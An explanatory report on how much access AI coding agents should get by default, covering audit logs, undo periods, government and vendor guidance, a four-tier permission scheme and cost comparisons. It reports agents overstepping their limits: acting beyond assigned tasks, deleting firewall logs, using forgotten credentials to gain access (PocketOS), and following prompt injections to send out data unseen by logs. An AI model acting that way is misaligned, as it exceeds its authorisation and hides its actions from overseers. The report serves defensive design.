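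Referring doubtful actions to a person doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compares three ways for people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day: approving every action, having a model refer doubtful actions to them, and writing standing rules in advance. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task. But across the study, people explicitly approved most of the overreach. Standing rules blocked less of it than the other two methods, partly because participants set most rules to "ask."

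### Reading the logs afterwards

An audit log records who did what, with which credential and when. It can't prevent the first bad action, but it can help someone stop the next one and repair the damage. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, check it against what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

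Suppose an agent working on the build fix for `shop` deletes a branch called `release-2`. The middle column below shows what the log might contain if the agent used the login of a developer named Maria. The right column shows what an investigator would want the log to contain.

| Question | Log under Maria's account | More useful log |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Maria | Build agent, run 4821, started by Maria |
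| What was the task? | Not recorded | Fix the failing build in `shop` |
| Which credential? | Maria's personal token | One-hour token issued for run 4821 |
| What happened? | Deleted branch `release-2` | Deleted branch `release-2` |
| What had the agent read? | Not recorded | Build log, issue 745 |

The middle column doesn't show whether Maria or her agent deleted the branch. If the agent was running overnight, Maria may not know either. The security team can't cancel the agent's access without also cancelling hers, and software that looks for unusual behaviour has to analyse her activity and the agent's mixed together. A separate agent account fixes most of this, though the company still has to record the task and who started it.

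Even a detailed log of actions can make an attack look normal. If a web page tricks an agent into sending data to a service the agent is allowed to use, the agent makes the request with a valid credential and the service accepts it. Anthropic says the log then shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator needs to know what the agent had read before it acted, so Surapani and colleagues distinguish between tracking who passed authority to whom and tracking where each piece of text came from.

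Keeping all that text is also risky, because it can contain passwords. Some of the leaked secrets Apiiro found were in saved conversations with agents, so a company that logs everything its agents read has to protect the logs as carefully as the credentials.

Isolation can also hide what an agent is doing. Companies often install security software on staff computers to watch for suspicious programs. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, this software could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what was happening inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs later, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company can keep the isolation and regain some visibility by sending the agent's requests through a proxy outside the virtual machine, which can log them where the agent can't alter the record.

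Somebody also has to look at the logs. METR took three weeks to notice that a thief was using its stolen key, and even a quick alert can't bring back data that has already leaked.

### Making mistakes reversible

Supervision therefore works best on actions that are slow, unusual and easy to undo. If an agent spends an afternoon rewriting the wrong files, a developer can notice, stop it and restore the old versions from Git. If it starts making thousands of requests to a service it has never used, an alert can prompt someone to cancel its token. Supervision is much weaker when an action takes seconds, can't be reversed or looks like ordinary work. Only a check beforehand can stop such an action, and both people and models sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

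Companies can change which group an action belongs to. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, gives people two days to notice a deletion that would otherwise be an instant loss. A customer's complaint that the data has disappeared can then come in time to recover it. The delay has to be long enough to cover a weekend, and the agent's credential must not allow it to skip the delay or purge data that is awaiting deletion.

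Separate backups help when there is no delay or nobody notices in time, as long as they are recent and the agent can't reach them with its credential. A company that backs up every night loses at most about a day's work.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system that rolls back a command's changes if the reviewer refuses it, then tells the agent why. This could help with commands like `python3 setup.py`, because the reviewer can judge what the command changed instead of guessing from its name. The system can't undo effects outside the test environment, such as a message sent to a customer or a request that an outside service has already carried out.

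The system has to provide an undo period, and a reviewer's belief that an action can be undone is not enough. In one test by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions even though it had rated the user's authorisation for them as low. In 15 of those cases, it gave as a reason that the action was reversible or limited in some way. Some developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues similarly rely on Git and backups to recover from an agent's mistakes. That is sensible if someone has checked that the backups cover whatever the agent can change. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make it clearer whether an action can be undone.

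Leaks are the main exception, since nobody can undo the copying of a secret. A company can replace a stolen key to stop further use of it, but it can't recover customer records or private code that a thief has already downloaded. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access protects data from deletion, but when the data is confidential, reading it may be the irreversible step. Backups and undo periods can therefore justify giving an agent more freedom to change things, but they don't make broad access to secrets safer.

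## What would a reasonable default policy look like?

Government agencies and technology companies have published a lot of advice on access for AI agents since late 2025. Nearly all of it favours narrow access, but little of it specifies which credentials a developer should give an agent to start with.

### Official and industry advice

The strictest advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued on 1 May 2026 by six cyber agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access," especially where it could reach confidential information or essential services. They want credentials to expire when the job is done, and a person to approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. The people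 who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

In one example, a company gives an agent permission to write almost anywhere on its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the work companies already give to coding agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, has since published more flexible advice. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC accepts that some agents will work in production with little human involvement. It tells organisations to decide how much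 autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A proxy can add these credentials to requests without showing them to the agent.

That advice dates from 20 August 2026 and is provisional, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In an earlier post from May, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC told organisations to "give agents only the minimum access they need, for the shortest time required."

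NIST is still seeking input on how to authorize agents. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed." The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence," the US government's current term for AI).

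NIST staff have been more definite about what to avoid. Their *Back to the Future* criticises five common practices: sharing people's credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad scopes, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. Running a coding agent on a developer's laptop can easily involve all five. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March that credential sharing was the most pressing security threat to agents, and "functionally equivalent to giving another person your password."

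OWASP's December 2025 list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, written with input from more than 100 contributors, includes identity and privilege abuse (OWASP, 2025). PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives the example of a powerful agent that passes all of its access to a helper that needs only a little. The security company Aikido describes OWASP's idea of "least agency," which means limiting how much an agent may do on its own as well as what it can reach.

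In its undated guidance, AWS tells companies to start an agent with no permissions and add only what each task requires. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents*, published on 16 July 2026, recommends treating every agent as a "first-class principal," with its own identity and a named human owner. It also recommends that the agent keep a minimal role and get extra permissions only for as long as a task needs them.

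These organisations broadly agree that agents should have their own identities, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and that a person should approve the most dangerous actions. They are less clear about how to set the limits. Microsoft warns that an agent with separate access to email, files, support tickets and code can combine them in ways nobody authorised. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name limits on combined access as one of the field's two main unsolved problems. The six agencies recommend human approval at many points, while NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking.

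The joint guidance, AWS's advice and Microsoft's post also don't estimate how much work narrow access would delay, or how large a loss it would have to prevent to justify the delay.

### A default in four tiers

One workable default sorts access into four tiers: access the agent can use without asking, access that software issues automatically for a single task, access that a person has to approve, and access the agent never gets.

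| Tier | What the agent can do | Usual credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Edit a copy of the project, install software in a sandbox, run tests, use a throwaway database | None, or passwords that work only inside the sandbox |
| Automatic | Read the task's repository, push to a new branch, open a draft pull request, download the project's packages, read relevant logs without personal data, change staging | One-hour GitHub App token, download-only registry token, temporary cloud role, staging database login |
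| Approved | Change production, publish a package, read customer data, write to many repositories, replace one account's keys | Temporary role, token or login for the approved action |
| Withheld | Act as the user, delete backups or logs, change its own permissions | The user's passwords, personal SSH keys and browser sessions, classic GitHub tokens, the cloud account's owner login |

A broker should hold the credential in the automatic and approved tiers wherever the service allows it. For example, an agent can safely use a mapping service's API key, even one that never expires, through a broker that accepts only map requests and limits their number.

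An action's tier depends on whether someone can undo it, whether it exposes confidential data, and whether it can lead to further permissions. An agent can change staging without approval if its credential works only there, because a team can rebuild staging. Reading customer data needs approval even though it changes nothing, because nobody can undo a leak. Replacing keys also needs approval, because a new key can give access to other systems.

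Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS already classifies every action on its services as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions, so a company doesn't have to sort thousands of permissions from scratch. It could start by allowing most reading automatically and requiring approval for managing permissions, then set separate rules for confidential data and for writing to production.

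The open tier should let an agent do almost anything inside a temporary machine that holds no secrets, because removing root access caused most of the drop in agents' success in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues. The machine still needs a limit on outgoing connections, because the project's own code may be private.

### Expiry, logs, exceptions and revocation

Automatic access ends when the task does, with a one-hour limit in case the software doesn't detect that the task has finished. If the task is still open, the agent can get a new token each hour, up to a total of perhaps eight hours. Approved access covers one action and expires after 15 minutes if unused. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

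Approval requests should go to a person through a channel the agent can't control. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* describes a system that sends the request to the reviewer's phone while the agent waits without the extra permission. The reviewer should see the exact resource, the likely effect, and whether that effect is reversible.

Each time the system issues a credential, it should log the agent's identity, its task, the person it is working for and the permissions it received. Microsoft also recommends an ID that links the agent's request to the resulting action in the other system, so that an investigator can trace it across logs. The six agencies advise denying agents write access to the logs, which would have stopped the updating agent in their example from deleting the firewall's records.

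Some jobs won't fit the default policy. Suppose an agent has to update a vulnerable library in 200 repositories. An owner could approve an exception that names those repositories, allows only new branches and draft pull requests, and ends after four hours.

Exceptions need an owner and an end date, or they become the new default. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent an administrator role to get a trial working and never narrow it afterward. It recommends fresh approval whenever the agent's work changes substantially, such as when an agent that only reported faults starts fixing them. AWS suggests checking every three months for permissions that agents no longer use. If people keep approving the same harmless request, it probably belongs in the automatic tier.

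Shutting down an agent has to include revoking its credentials, because another agent or a thief can still use any tokens left active. The emergency procedure should block new credentials, cancel existing ones, and cut the agent's connections to the network and the model. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" in this way. Microsoft recommends rehearsing the procedure, including how to repair common kinds of damage. A rehearsal might reveal that a service keeps accepting a cancelled token for another half hour.

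### Developers and companies of different sizes

Most official advice is written for organisations with staff to carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate lists large organisations and government as the audience for the joint guidance, and NIST's project starts with businesses because they have more control over their agents. A solo developer has no security team and approves the agent's requests while also wanting the job finished.

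A solo developer can limit an agent's access mainly by choosing where it runs. A hosted environment or a local container can hold one project and none of the developer's personal keys. The developer can create a fine-grained GitHub token that covers only that project and expires after a week. This gives the agent broader access than a separate token for each task would, but takes only a few minutes to set up. Production passwords stay out of the agent's environment, and the hosting service applies database changes after the developer merges them. Backups go into a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open.

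A company with 15 employees can run its agents through a GitHub App, require a second person to review changes to the main branch, and keep staging in a different cloud account from production. At least two people need to know how to approve requests and revoke tokens, in case one is on holiday. The company probably doesn't need to build its own broker, because hosted agents and existing sandbox products include one.

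A large company has more to lose and can spread the cost of proper systems over many more tasks. It can keep a central register of agents, issue tokens from its task-tracking system, and have its services check every request. The six agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from such a register. Large companies also have more agents that pass work to one another, so somebody has to examine what those agents can do together. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first, then extending this to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work.

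Even a large company may take years to remove all standing access. Okta, which sells tools for doing this, admits that it may require changes to every system an agent uses, and that companies may have to do it in stages. The sensible place to start is with credentials that can destroy production data, open customer records or create other credentials.

### When narrow access is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how the costs compare. The dollar figures in this comparison are assumptions, not measurements.

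Suppose narrow access costs $5 per task in delays. Suppose also that it cuts the worst loss from $500,000 to $5,000, because the agent can damage one test system instead of the production database. The saving is $495,000 each time the worst happens, so narrow access pays when:

chance of the loss per task > $5 / ($500,000 − $5,000), or about 1 in 99,000

If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year, the delays cost $50,000 a year. The company breaks even if restricting access prevents one such loss about every ten years.

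Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed situation | Cost of narrow access per task | Worst loss with broad access | Worst loss with narrow access | Narrow access pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database in reach | $5 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Same database, token issued automatically | $0.05 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 9.9 million |
| Same database, work waits for a person | $100 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 4,950 |
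| Migration that can still damage the main database | $5 | $500,000 | $400,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Disposable test data | $5 | $100 | $50 | 1 in 10 |

Broad access is clearly the better default for disposable test data. Unless an agent ruined the data in more than one task in ten, rebuilding it would be cheaper than restricting access. This holds only if the data is disposable and the credential reaches nothing else. Many companies test on copies of real customer records, which are not disposable, and a test password that also works in production would put the task back in the first row.

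The chance of a serious loss is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to a prompt injection, 0.1% of injections succeed (the rate on the benchmark Anthropic reported), and every success causes the full loss. The chance is then one in a million per task, and narrow access saves about 50 cents, which wouldn't justify a $5 delay. But if half of the injections succeed, as they did against one of Copilot's models in Adversa's test, the chance rises to one in 2,000 and the saving to almost $250.

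Because the risk estimate can vary by a factor of 500, making narrow access cheaper is more useful than arguing over the exact risk. At five cents per task, narrow access costs less than the expected losses it prevents, even under the optimistic assumption about attacks and without counting the agent's own mistakes. This is the main reason to put routine access in the automatic tier and reserve human approval for rare actions.

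Setup costs matter too. A $20,000 token-issuing system adds 20 cents per task if a company runs 100,000 tasks, but $40 per task if it runs only 500. At 500 tasks, the break-even point in the first row rises from 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 11,000. Small teams therefore do better with ready-made tools.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of narrow access. It assumes a loss is equally likely either way, although narrower access also makes some accidents impossible. It counts only the worst loss, when smaller ones are probably more common. It also treats a $500,000 loss as ten times as bad as a $50,000 loss, but the larger one could put a small company out of business. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of tasks that fail because the agent lacks a permission. If one task in 50 fails and costs $100 to redo, that adds an average of $2 per task.

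### Who should set the default?

Four parties can influence what an agent reaches when nobody makes a decision, and each has some reason to prefer a loose default.

Agent vendors control the first few minutes of use, so they are best placed to decide whether the agent runs in a sandbox and whether it can see the user's keys. But a product that works immediately with the developer's existing logins makes a better first impression than one that requires a new token, and the customer usually suffers the loss if the agent deletes something. Bad publicity does hurt vendors, though, and they already disagree about how much friction users will accept, since Codex turns its local sandbox on by default and Claude Code doesn't.

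The services that issue tokens, such as GitHub and Railway, can enforce a limit on every agent regardless of who made it. A single all-purpose token is simpler to build and explain, and causes fewer support requests about permission errors. But if a service offers only broad tokens, an agent vendor can't make up for that except by putting a broker in front of the service.

Employers know which data matters, and they pay for much of the damage. But NIST observes that managers are under pressure to show a return on their AI spending. Within a company, the team using the agent benefits from faster work, while the security team deals with any leak. An employer should decide what belongs in each tier, but many will keep whatever defaults the vendor and the service supply.

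Regulators can require vendors to ship safe settings, which would prevent companies from competing by loosening them. A regulator that doesn't act avoids complaints about slowing local businesses and doesn't have to write rules that could soon be out of date. Detailed rules would be premature while NIST is still collecting comments and the NCSC expects to replace its advice. A more modest requirement that agents and services offer narrow, revocable credentials would stay current longer.

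Token issuers and agent vendors should probably make narrow credentials the default and let employers broaden them where they have a reason. An employer can then make an exception for its own systems without exposing every other customer.

### GitHub's workflow tokens

GitHub has tightened a similar default. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, gives each job a temporary token for the repository it runs in. For years, that token normally let the job write to the repository as well as read it, whether or not the job needed to. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new personal repositories and for new organisations outside an existing enterprise account.

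Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings, and a new repository in an older organisation still inherited that organisation's setting. This avoided breaking automation that people relied on. If a job in a new repository needs to write, it fails with a permission error, and its author can request the missing permission in the workflow file. Administrators can also switch the default back.

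There is little public evidence about how many attacks the change prevented. The study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, which found that almost every GitHub workflow had excess access, dates from 2022. It shows that GitHub had reason to act but doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

The default still seems to matter, because only about a third of the workflow files in Madatha's more recent study declared any permission limits, and the rest presumably relied on the default. Where that default is read-only, it protects even people who never think about permissions.

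Agent vendors could copy GitHub's approach by applying a narrow default to new installations and giving existing users time to adjust. But this would take longer to help users whose laptops already contain years of old keys. A coding agent's needs are also harder to predict than a workflow's. GitHub could rely on workflow authors to add a line to a file, but an agent needs a quick way to get another permission partway through a job.

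### Objections to a narrow default

Developers may turn off a narrow default. If an agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, many users will give it an administrator's token and forget about it. This is a serious objection to a default that relies on frequent approvals, and it is why routine access has to be automatic. NIST makes a similar point about consumer products, saying the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". Some people will still override the narrow default, but a broad one would expose them anyway, along with everyone who would have kept the narrow one.

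As models make fewer mistakes and resist more attacks, the delays caused by some restrictions could eventually cost more than the losses they prevent. If the chance of a $500,000 loss fell from 1 in 20,000 tasks to 1 in 200,000, a $5 delay would no longer be worthwhile, but a five-cent one still would. The six agencies recommend expanding access gradually as an organisation gains experience with an agent, and pulling it back after failures. That experience is a better basis for loosening the default than a vendor's claim that its newest model is more careful.

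A narrow token can also give false confidence if the agent can still reach broader credentials. NIST warns that an agent with strict limits may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. PocketOS's agent did this. A company therefore has to remove the old credentials, or move the agent away from them, before a new token will help much. For a developer with ten years of keys on a laptop, moving the agent into a clean environment is probably quicker than finding every key.

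The four tiers are weakest against combinations of permissions. An agent might automatically get permission to read a private repository and to post in a public one, which together would let it publish private code. A ceiling like the one Parkinson and colleagues propose would block some of these combinations, but it couldn't track data that one agent passes to an unrelated one through a shared file or a chat channel. Until there is a better way to track what agents can do together, sensitive tasks will need separate agents, with a person checking anything that passes between them.
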